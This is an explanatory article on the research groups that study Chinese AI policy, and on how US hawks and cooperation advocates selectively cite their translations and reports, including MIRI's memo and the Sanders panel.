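# China-Watching Research Groups and the Rival AI Safety Camps That Cite Them

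## The research groups and the two camps that rely on them

A China-watching group is a research group outside the Chinese government that studies Chinese policy from Chinese-language sources, data or fieldwork. Few such groups cover artificial intelligence, and eight of them produce much of the work that English-language readers see. The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are in Washington, DigiChina is at Stanford, and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is in Berlin. The China Media Project and the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis cover Chinese politics more broadly. ChinaTalk and ChinAI are newsletters.

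People on opposite sides of the AI safety debate depend on this work. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) laid out an argument that often comes up in that debate: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The conclusion that America can't slow down therefore depends on a claim about China. Thompson kept meeting people in the AI industry who began "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and went on to defend American strategy. For the article, he called and emailed a dozen people who do study China and AI, including Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. Anyone else who wants to test the claim about China will probably rely, directly or indirectly, on the same few people.

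### What each group does

| Group | Began | People | Main product | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie China AI Initiative | Papers on AI rules in print by 2023 | Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer | Long explanatory papers | Chinese sources, fieldwork, data |
| DigiChina | 2017 | Graham Webster | Translations with commentary | Translation by a network of specialists |
| CSET | 2019 | Helen Toner, Ben Murphy | Translations and data reports | In-house translators, large datasets |
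| MERICS | 2013 | Rebecca Arcesati, Antonia Hmaidi, Wendy Chang | Reports and briefings | Policy analysis, data |
| China Media Project | 2004 | David Bandurski, Alex Colville | Studies of media and Party language | Close reading of Chinese media |
| Center for China Analysis | 2022 | Kevin Rudd, Jing Qian | Papers on politics and policy | Chinese sources, expert dialogues |
| ChinaTalk | 2017 | Jordan Schneider | Newsletter and podcast | Interviews, original analysis |
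| ChinAI | 2018 | Jeffrey Ding | Weekly newsletter | Translation |

DigiChina began as an informal group of specialists at various think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people who could not read them, as Webster recalled in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* (about 2020). New America, a Washington think tank, took the project in, and the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands contributed staff and student researchers. By the time of the interview, more than 40 people had written for it and produced over 80 translations and analyses. DigiChina moved to Stanford in March 2021, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). It usually publishes translated documents, and on bigger occasions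 it adds a forum of specialists. In April 2023, it published an English translation of China's draft rules on generative AI a day after the regulator released them.

CSET keeps its translators on staff. Their manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, and the team produced 357 translations of Chinese and Russian documents in the centre's first three years. Few other groups can match CSET's data work. Its researchers collected roughly 3,000 AI-related tenders and contracts that the People's Liberation Army had published, and used language models to extract the details. Toner told Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), that a team of CSET's size can test several models against each other and validate the results, which a lone researcher cannot easily do. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a first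 study identified the suppliers, which included newer vendors as well as the army's traditional state-owned contractors, and a second, in 2026, began examining what the army wanted to buy. Purchasing records are good evidence because an army that asks for bids has usually decided to spend money, but they miss whatever it buys in secret.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, runs ChinAI almost alone. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, he describes it as a bet that the people who know most about Chinese AI are Chinese people writing in Chinese. He therefore translates journalists, think-tank researchers and bloggers as well as government departments. Readers learn about subjects that official documents would leave out, such as price wars among chatbot companies and teenagers who befriend chatbots. USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023), a note for a US congressional commission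 on China, reported that ChinAI had more than 12,000 subscribers.

The Carnegie group typically publishes long papers, each on a single question. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) covers the rules for algorithms and chatbots, and a later paper traces those rules to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and the more intellectual kind of corporate lobbying. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote about CnAISDA, a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Sheehan worked in China from 2010 to 2016, including time as a newspaper correspondent (Sheehan, *About Matt*). Singer organises "Track 2" dialogues, in which American and Chinese experts talk without committing their governments.

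The other institutes focus less on AI. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, set up MERICS to study contemporary China. MERICS's *Digital China* programme has specialists in digital policy, semiconductors, data science and hacking. The institute has been under Chinese sanctions since 2021. Two journalists, Qian Gang and Yuen-ying Chan, started the China Media Project at the University of Hong Kong. According to its *About Us* page, the project now operates from the United States with a research hub in Taipei, and it specialises in the political vocabulary of the Communist Party. That skill matters for AI because a new phrase in Party media may or may not signal a change of policy. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, founded the Center for China Analysis with Jing Qian, and AI is one of many subjects it covers.

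People move between these groups and write for one another. Schneider contributed to DigiChina while living in Beijing. ChinaTalk's forerunner was then publishing weekly translations of articles from the Chinese app WeChat, according to DigiChina's *Jordan Schneider*. Nick Corvino went from a fellowship at ChinaTalk to Carnegie. Zilan Qian holds a post at Carnegie and has written for ChinaTalk on Chinese ideas of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Toner joined a DigiChina forum in 2025. When two groups agree about a Chinese document, they may therefore not have reached that view independently, and their agreement should count for somewhat less than it seems to.

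Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, takes part in the Chinese debate on AI safety that the other groups describe from outside. It also publishes in English, and in May 2024 Ding pointed readers to the launch of its report on the state of AI safety in China. Concordia's staff hear things that a researcher in Washington does not. But they also have a stake in how Chinese safety work looks abroad, so a claim that rests on Concordia alone needs a second source more than most claims do.

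### Hawks and cooperation advocates

Hawks are people in the AI safety debate who want to keep or widen the US lead over China, usually through export controls, and who doubt that Beijing would keep agreements. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that the United States should keep its lead. Chhabra (2025) said the Communist Party "knows where it is behind" and was mobilising vast resources to catch up with the United States and pass it. Chhabra described advanced chips as the main means of preventing this.

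Cooperation advocates want talks, shared safety practices or treaties with China. One of them is Singer, a co-director of the Carnegie group. In a May article, Singer (2026) argued that some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, need to be adopted worldwide, and that the United States and China have to lay the foundation for everyone else. Singer granted that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy, but thought 2026 was much better than 2024.

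Many people fit neither description. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on risk could keep up, as a cooperation advocate might. But the essay also warned that simply not building the technology could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and had pressed for tighter controls on chips, while also supporting work with China on safety. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on an earlier Amodei essay, the AI risk blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but objected to the adversarial framing around them.

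Ding thinks Anthropic left out a downside of combining chip controls with talks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding argued that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if governments come to rely on on-chip verification, in which the hardware itself helps to show what a computer is doing. If China were cut off from American chips, it would have little reason to accept such a scheme and would own fewer of the chips it covers. Ding allowed that the tradeoff might be worthwhile and asked only that its advocates admit the downside.

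Since one person can support both policies, the real disagreement is about what Beijing would do if Washington slowed down or signed an agreement. Beijing might slow down too, or it might use the time to catch up. Either answer is a forecast based on the documents, interviews and data that the China-watching groups supply.

### Why so few people can check the readings

Language is the first obstacle. According to Ding in 2019, as summarised in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), most Chinese AI researchers can read English, and nearly every major Western research development is translated into Chinese immediately, but very little is translated from Chinese into English. So a Chinese researcher can check what an American writer says about American AI policy, but an American reader usually cannot do the same with Chinese writing on Chinese AI policy.

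Software has narrowed that gap. Schneider remarked to Toner that CSET was founded before anybody could ask ChatGPT what the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, had printed. But a machine translation of one document does not show whether the document matters, who drafted it, or which sentences repeat ten years of standard phrasing. Some words are also hard to translate. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them.

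Official English translations are a poor substitute for the Chinese originals. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* describes critical differences between Chinese foreign policy texts and their official translations across a wide range of statements. It draws on a comparison of selected passages from 91 speeches and policy documents issued between 2013 and 2019. Simple clumsiness is an unlikely explanation, because the foreign ministry's translators are strictly selected graduates of China's top universities. The study dealt with foreign policy, so it doesn't prove that translations of AI documents have the same problem, but it is a good reason to start from the Chinese text.

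Specialists differ on how much a reader of Chinese can find out. Webster complained that people in Washington treat Chinese technology policy as a secret when much of it is public to anyone who reads the language. Tanner Greer, who directs another translation project, the Center for Strategic Translation, was gloomier in City Journal's *Parsing China*: most archives are closed to outsiders, officials no longer grant interviews, and visas are hard to get. The two are partly talking about different things. Published rules are easy to find, but the arguments inside the Party that produced them mostly are not, and the forecast that divides the camps depends heavily on those arguments. For example, when the internet regulator opened its first cybersecurity review in July 2021, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion in New York, DigiChina noted that the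 regulator did not specify its reasons.

Visits would help, but even leading specialists make few. Toner spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Mandarin and the Chinese AI scene. A green card application, the pandemic and small children then kept Toner away until a five-day trip to Shanghai for a large AI conference in 2025. Readers of Toner's account of that trip have no practical way to repeat it.

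### Who issues what in Beijing

Chinese AI documents come from several bodies with different jobs. The Politburo (the two dozen or so people who lead the Party) and the State Council (the government's cabinet) are at the top. Below them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most to AI companies. It is the Party-run regulator of the internet and public AI services. A public AI service must pass the CAC's filing process (备案), which combines registration with testing, before it launches. CSET noted that an earlier rule also requires companies to file details of the recommendation algorithms they use. The CAC supervises TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes AI safety standards.

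The ministries have more interest in growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software, and it wants Chinese firms to build and buy AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and experiments. One of its announcements, which CSET translated, added four AI pilot zones to the seven it had created in 2019. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. It issues public warnings about technology and foreign spies but does not license chatbots. A Chinese official deciding whether to meet a foreign researcher has reason to keep the ministry in mind.

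A claim about what "China believes" can therefore rest on a paper from just one of these offices. If an industry ministry plan hardly mentions danger, or a CAC document mentions little else, that may reflect the office's job more than Beijing's view.

The type of document matters as much as the author. The table runs roughly from the most legal force to the least.

| Type | Usual issuer | Whom it binds | Example |
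|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress | Companies, citizens and officials | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Rule ("measures", "provisions") | CAC, often with ministries | Companies, on pain of penalties | Rules on generative AI services |
| Standard | TC260 | Often nobody on paper; in practice, companies that need to pass a filing | Safety requirements for generative AI |
| Plan or opinion | State Council, planning and industry ministries | Officials, who have to carry it out | AI+ Initiative |
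| Framework | TC260 | Nobody | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Speech | Xi Jinping and other leaders | Nobody, in law | Xi's remarks on AI, April 2025 |

A binding rule can still be unclear. Ding's newsletter quotes a study of the regulation that requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry. The regulation does not specify which entities count as providers or how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. It was also doubtful, according to the study, that the ministry could handle all the reports. Draft rules are another problem, because the CAC publishes them for comment and then changes them. Scholars also circulate model laws, which may look like statutes but have no official force. DigiChina held a forum on one such proposal, for a national AI law, in August 2023.

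Official texts rank differently by political weight than by legal force. A speech by Xi places no legal duty on companies, but ministries will write plans and rules to fit it, so a reader can learn more about the next few years from it than from a technical standard. Xi gave his April 2025 remarks at the Politburo's second study session on AI, after a first in 2018. DigiChina asked eight specialists what was new, old and missing in the remarks. Chhabra cited them to the Senate that December as evidence of how hard China is trying to overtake the United States.

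## What hawks and cooperation advocates take from the same research

Chhabra cited Xi's April 2025 remarks as a sign of China's ambition. Months earlier, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) had used the same remarks to show that China's leaders worry about AI going wrong. It cited the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the official summary, along with the summary's plans for technical monitoring and emergency response. Neither use is dishonest, because the remarks contain both ambition and worry, but a reader who saw only one account would not guess at the rest.

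The work of the China-watching groups gets the same treatment, and it is possible to see how by following citations back to their sources.

### MIRI's list of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such an agreement would need China. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page memo from July 2026, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate.

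| Kind of source | Footnotes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| China-watching groups | 1 (DigiChina), 11 (Carnegie) | 2 |
| Concordia AI | 16 | 1 |
| Web pages of the Chinese government and CnAISDA | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 5 |
| British government | 9 | 1 |
| Video recordings of speeches and panels | 3, 17 | 2 |
| News and opinion outlets | 4, 6, 12, 13, 18 | 5 |
| Open letters on AI risk | 14, 15 | 2 |

The two footnotes to China-watching groups support very little. MIRI uses DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan to show how long China has been willing to engage on governance. But the same plan, with its goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, first made Washington fear a race. The Carnegie paper supports only the fact that Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao are among CnAISDA's leaders.

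All of MIRI's sources are in English, which makes the memo easy to check but also affects what is in it. Nearly all of the statements were made at least partly for a foreign audience, whether at Davos, at the UN Security Council, at the 2023 British AI summit, or on a video link to a US senator. Officials of any country tend to talk about cooperation on such occasions. The memo includes almost nothing that Chinese ministries tell companies and local officials at home, and none of its twelve entries is a Chinese law or a rule that binds a company.

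MIRI's memo dates the founding of CnAISDA, which it calls "China's own AI safety institute", to June 2025. Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie paper is MIRI's source, put the launch in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as does Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie paper came out in June, so someone at MIRI may have mistaken its publication date for the launch date. The error is small, but it lets MIRI describe a warning Yao gave that June as coming "not long after" the founding, when four months had passed.

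The caveats that the memo leaves out matter more. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA did not seem designed to test models at home, as the British and American institutes do, and that its exact relationship with the government was unclear. They also thought the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". If so, CnAISDA is good evidence that China will come to international meetings but weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own AI, which is what MIRI needs to show.

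I would be a mistake to assume that MIRI combed the paper for good news and suppressed the bad.

The memo also leaves out material from the paper that would have helped MIRI's case, such as the April 2025 remarks and safety commitments from seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Someone probably just took three names from the paper.

Another weakness is that MIRI gives every statement the same weight. Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and an article by the deputy director of a Tsinghua University research centre each get a bullet point. Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of the twelve entries. Singer and colleagues think people like Zeng have real influence, but they also describe CnAISDA's mission as a minority position within Chinese AI policy. Readers who only count quotations will come away too optimistic,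 although MIRI does give everyone's job title, so careful readers can tell ministers from professors.

The best evidence in the memo is Xi's keynote, in which he spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but she thought it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. MIRI may have finished its memo before the forum appeared. It had less excuse for missing Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. MIRI cites Concordia only for an interview in which Zeng says that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

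### Control against speed

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treats AI as a contest with China. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about superintelligence, but neither agreed to slow down. After the visit, Channing Lee, the think tank's director for global partnerships, published *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee (2026) argued that Americans weigh safety against speed, while Beijing mainly weighs control against speed. Lee says the Party wants AI adopted quickly and everywhere, as long as it keeps control of information, data and social order.

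The argument relies largely on two translations. Lee supports the point about speed with a link to CSET's English version of the AI+ Initiative, which sets targets for adoption. The evidence on control is an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who put political security first among the risks of AI. Lee links to a translation of it on Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter about China.

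Lee keeps more of the contrary evidence than MIRI does. Lee's essay covers the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "red lines" for dangerous models and the loss-of-control risks in the newest AI Safety Governance Framework. Lee also admits that ministries do not divide neatly into a control camp and a speed camp, since the industry ministry helped to issue the rules on labelling AI content. But Lee calls Chen's essay "the clearest evidence", and Chen runs a ministry that hunts spies, so it is unsurprising that the essay begins with hostile forces. Lee also gives no source for the claim that China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, although the whole contrast depends on it.

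Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" over AI. The question is fair for the older official term "controllable", which Arcesati says can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It applies less well to "loss of control", the phrase Xi used in July, which Arcesati takes to mean AI systems misbehaving.

MIRI and Lee disagree about fewer facts than their titles suggest. Both, for example, cite the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Chinese academics signed in 2023. MIRI sees the signatures as a promising signal, while Lee sees them as the work of a small community. They disagree about how much influence those academics have in Beijing. The Carnegie paper that MIRI cites for three names is largely about that question.

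### The "governance offensive"

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, May 2026) gives hawks a reason to distrust Chinese safety diplomacy even when it is polite and constructive. Wong and Fedasiuk, who both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argue that China spreads its rules through international standards bodies, agreements with other governments, and above all sales of cheap data centres and networks that come with Chinese advisers. When a country adopts Chinese-style rules, Chinese models already comply, while an American company has to build a special version, censor its model, or leave the market.

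Their evidence is mostly regulation, and they name no China-watching group. One TC260 standard directs developers to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. They also report that China filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations in 2025, but acknowledge that people dispute whether such numbers reflect skill or just volume.

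MIRI quotes speeches to foreigners, while Wong and Fedasiuk quote rules that bind companies. The rules are better evidence of what a Chinese developer has to do today, but very weak evidence of what agreements Beijing would sign, since a government can censor chatbots and still fear losing control of them. Wong and Fedasiuk's description of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers sovereignty, "values alignment" and ideological safety, but leaves out the loss-of-control risks that Lee found in the latest version.

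Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may be "more performative than substantive" but argue that Beijing gains from it anyway. Singer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the government's motives for backing CnAISDA, which is the caveat that MIRI left out. But they also wrote that the experts involved "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks", a finding that Wong and Fedasiuk do not mention. Each side could have found both its main point and the best objection to it in Singer and colleagues' Carnegie paper.

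Some China-watchers share part of the worry. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. Schaefer added that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had not been very successful, and wanted to see more countries join before believing in this one.

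### The Sanders panel

Wong and Fedasiuk began their article with an event on Capitol Hill. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of about 75 minutes on the dangers of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger took part, and Xue and Zeng joined from China by video. Xue objected to the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries and proposed "safe zones" where they could work together despite their rivalry.

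Before the panel began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Two weeks later, Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took a middle view. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he accepted that the US government might talk to China about AI but wanted it to do so "from a position of strength".

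Much of the criticism was about who the Chinese speakers were. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee that the science ministry backs, and that Zeng has ties to it too. The critics saw these connections as a reason not to listen to the two men, while MIRI sees their standing in China as a reason to quote them. Both reactions make some sense. A scientist with no official connections can speak freely but reveals little about Beijing, while a well-connected one may know what officials think but must be careful about contradicting them. It is harder to justify calling Xue a mouthpiece when he talks about cooperation and an independent scholar when he says something less welcome, or the reverse.

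Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript of the panel, and MIRI's quotations match it almost exactly. But Zeng was more hopeful than the memo suggests, and the memo omits the following remarks. Sanders read out a version of Zeng's remark about ants, including its ending, that the biggest obstacle to coexistence lies in humans. Zeng explained that people could learn to treat other species better and then teach AI to be "super altruistic". He supported stopping superintelligence for now, because nobody knows how to make it safe, but added, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." Xue told Sanders that China tries to balance innovation with safety and avoids heavy punishments except where there is clear danger to the public.

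Sanders has since gone further than either guest. Axios reported in September that he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### Specialists against the race story

About a week after the panel, the AI news site Transformer published *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a long attack on the idea that America is racing China to AGI. It traces how technology companies used the idea to win defence contracts and fend off regulation, then quotes China specialists on whether it is true. Sheehan said the Party thinks of AI "in a very instrumental way", as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. Webster said most Chinese writing has no equivalent of the American "heroic narrative" of AGI.

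Both are well placed to say so, but they are answering a narrower question than the one hawks ask. Chhabra's case for chip controls requires only that China could catch up and would use powerful AI against American interests, whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in AGI. Transformer also emphasizes that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI. A plan for spreading AI through industry would naturally focus on that, so the omission is weak evidence, for the same reason that Chen's essay is weak evidence for Lee. The article does acknowledge that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

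Transformer's choice of whom to quote also helps its argument. All the China specialists it quotes, including people from two China-watching groups, doubt the race story, and the people it quotes in favour are executives, investors and politicians. Quoting Wong or Fedasiuk, who study China for a living, would have broken that pattern. So would quoting some of the people at CSET, a third China-watching group. The article presents CSET as one of the organisations that helped turn the race story into the Biden administration's policy of containing China. Citing *Wired*, it traces the 2022 chip controls to several people, including Chhabra, whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

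### Testimony to Congress

Members of Congress hear from the groups directly. On 30 April, the day after the Sanders panel, Andrew Lohn, who leads a small CSET team that studies AI and cybersecurity, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), was for a hearing called "Taking a Bigger Byte: China's Expanding Strategy for Data Dominance", a topic that gave witnesses little reason to discuss shared safety standards. Earlier CSET testimony, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, had a broader scope and covered how China governs AI as well as Chinese investment and leading institutions.

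Two weeks before Lohn, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told members that Chinese distillation of American models was serious but didn't fully explain China's progress. As evidence of real innovation, Chan showed a chart from a Carnegie study by Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang and said Chinese researchers had made up as much as half of those at a top AI conference in 2022. The study's title asks whether top Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States. Some of the people in the chart may therefore work for American laboratories, so the chart is weaker evidence of Chinese laboratories' strength than it first appears.

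Chan's testimony, a version of which Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, does not fit neatly into either camp. Chan wrote that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming at AGI, which is much what Sheehan told Transformer. But Chan also made a point that hawks would emphasise, writing that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack as well as defence.

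At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, relied on other sources. Several of his notes cite OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and he quoted one of the committee's own reports. On distillation, he could hardly avoid relying on the American companies, because they hold the records of who has been querying their models. Skill in reading Chinese documents cannot replace those records. But a second source would be useful, because the companies compete with the Chinese laboratories they accuse.

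### What a handful of citations cannot show

These documents show that people in both camps use the groups' work and sometimes choose the document that suits them, but not how common this is. MIRI's memo, for example, does not show that cooperation advocates habitually drop caveats. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reported Sheehan's view that a Party journal had just printed the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post immediately added that some readers might take the article as the journal's own opinion, and that the article did not call for slowing down.

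Footnotes also don't measure influence. A Senate aide can change their mind after reading a Carnegie paper and never cite it, while MIRI can cite one and use only the names in it. Counting mentions of China doesn't measure influence either. Transformer found more than 30 in OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan, which shows how useful OpenAI found the subject but not where its information came from.

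A proper count would start from a complete set of documents, such as all the testimony the commission received in one year. A researcher would then check each citation of a China-watching group against the original and record whether it kept both the claim and its main caveat. Doing the same for a year of publications by groups that favour cooperation would show whether one camp is more careless than the other.

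## Translations of Chinese policy documents

MIRI and Lee both rely on English translations of Chinese documents. Anyone who reads Chinese can check a translation against the original, which should make translations the least disputable work a China-watching group publishes, but everyone else depends on choices that a translator and an editor made, sometimes in a hurry and years ago.

### How a translation is made

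CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* is a typical translation. It opens with a headnote describing the document as a draft regulation that would require companies, universities and other developers to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. The headnote is followed by a link to an archived copy of the Chinese text, in case the original page moves or disappears. A numbered note in the translation explains that 境内, which CSET translates as "within the People's Republic of China", literally means "inside the borders" and excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Three other notes link to CSET's translations of the laws and rules that the draft cites.

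The headnote is more interpretive than the notes. It describes the committees' job as confirming that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The article on the draft's scope lists human health, human dignity, the environment, public order and sustainable development. "Public order" in a Chinese regulation may well mean what the headnote implies, but that is an interpretation, and someone who reads only the headnote will mistake it for the draft's wording.

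CSET also buys translations from outside companies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a complete AI statute in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The title page of CSET's English version credits the company Etcetera Language Group with the translation and Ben Murphy with the editing. This version came out about seven weeks after the Chinese original.

CSET's translation, though edited, seems to get the title wrong. "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" sounds like a government draft on which professors may comment. The Chinese, 学者建议稿, more naturally means a draft proposed by scholars, and the same page lists the authors as six academics and an engineer at a state-affiliated institute. The headnote also calls the text "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", so an American who reads only the English could easily mistake the professors' proposal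 for a government one.

DigiChina's early translations were more of a joint effort among colleagues. *Full Translation* (2017), of the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, lists Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania as translators. They thanked another specialist for comments, accepted responsibility for any errors and gave an email address for corrections. They finished within twelve days of the plan's release. The translation uses both "defense" and "defence", which suggests that they divided the text. When Webster reposted it in October 2018, he noted that the email address had changed and that "Next Generation" in the plan's name was now "New Generation". For a smaller industry ministry plan from December 2017, DigiChina's *Translation* lists Triolo and Kania as translators and Webster as editor, which is closer to CSET's division of labour.

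### The 2017 plan and its two readings

Under the plan, Chinese AI was to be in step with "globally advanced levels" by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and "achieve world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The sentence on governance, "China will actively participate in global governance of AI", comes at the end of a paragraph about law and ethics in the fifth of six parts. The plan also promises research on shared problems and deeper cooperation on international rules.

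American defence circles responded quickly to the 2030 goal. In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, whose think tank would later publish Lee's essay, told a Washington audience that the United States needed its own AI strategy. He expected China to catch up in about five years and then pull ahead "extremely quickly". According to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), the speech reminded Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, of Khrushchev's "We will bury you". CNN (2017) reported Work's view that America faced another "Sputnik moment". According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen made a similar comparison with the space race in a sponsored *Atlantic* article.

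The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on China, republished DigiChina's translation in the series *In Their Own Words*. The institute's *US China AI Competition Factors* (2021) describes the two countries' pursuit of technology as "a race, but it is one without end (hopefully)".

People summarized the plan in more competitive terms than its text used. In an interview with SparkGov, Work described the first deadline, "in simplistic terms", as catching up with the United States by 2020, although the sentence about 2020 names no country. AI safety researchers also soon picked up the reading of the plan as a race. In a passage on "arms race" rhetoric, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) paraphrased the 2030 goal as "being the global leader in AI technology" and put it next to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the world.

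Some of the goal's force in English comes from the word "primary". In the Chinese, 世界主要人工智能创新中心, the word 主要 can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world centre for AI innovation" is also possible. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), a study of how Chinese models handle minority languages, uses "major AI innovation center". DigiChina's translators also used "major" for 主要 near the start of the plan, in "the world's major developed countries". But with the milder translation, hawks would lose a superlative and little else, because the same sentence still has "world-leading levels" and the plan's first paragraph has "first-mover advantage". The latter phrase also appears in another English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), so it isn't unique to DigiChina's translation.

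MIRI began its July 2026 memo by saying that China had signalled willingness to engage "since at least 2017". The footnote cites the whole translation without quoting it, though MIRI presumably had the governance sentence in mind. In October, MIRI corrected the founding date of CnAISDA and added a passage from the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, but kept the opening line and its footnote.

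The plan supports MIRI's claim in a narrow sense, because the State Council wrote that China would take part in global governance. But that promise has no deadline or budget, while the 2030 goal has dates and industry targets. The State Council also tells officials to encourage Chinese companies to "participate in or lead the development of international standards". Taking part in global governance could therefore mean accepting limits, or it could mean what Wong and Fedasiuk worry about.

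Gregory Allen quoted both passages in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which he wrote for CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, after four trips to China. He concluded that China's leaders saw AI as critical to military and economic power, and that Chinese officials were worried about an arms race. In his view, China's military AI programmes did not prove that the worry was fake, since countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

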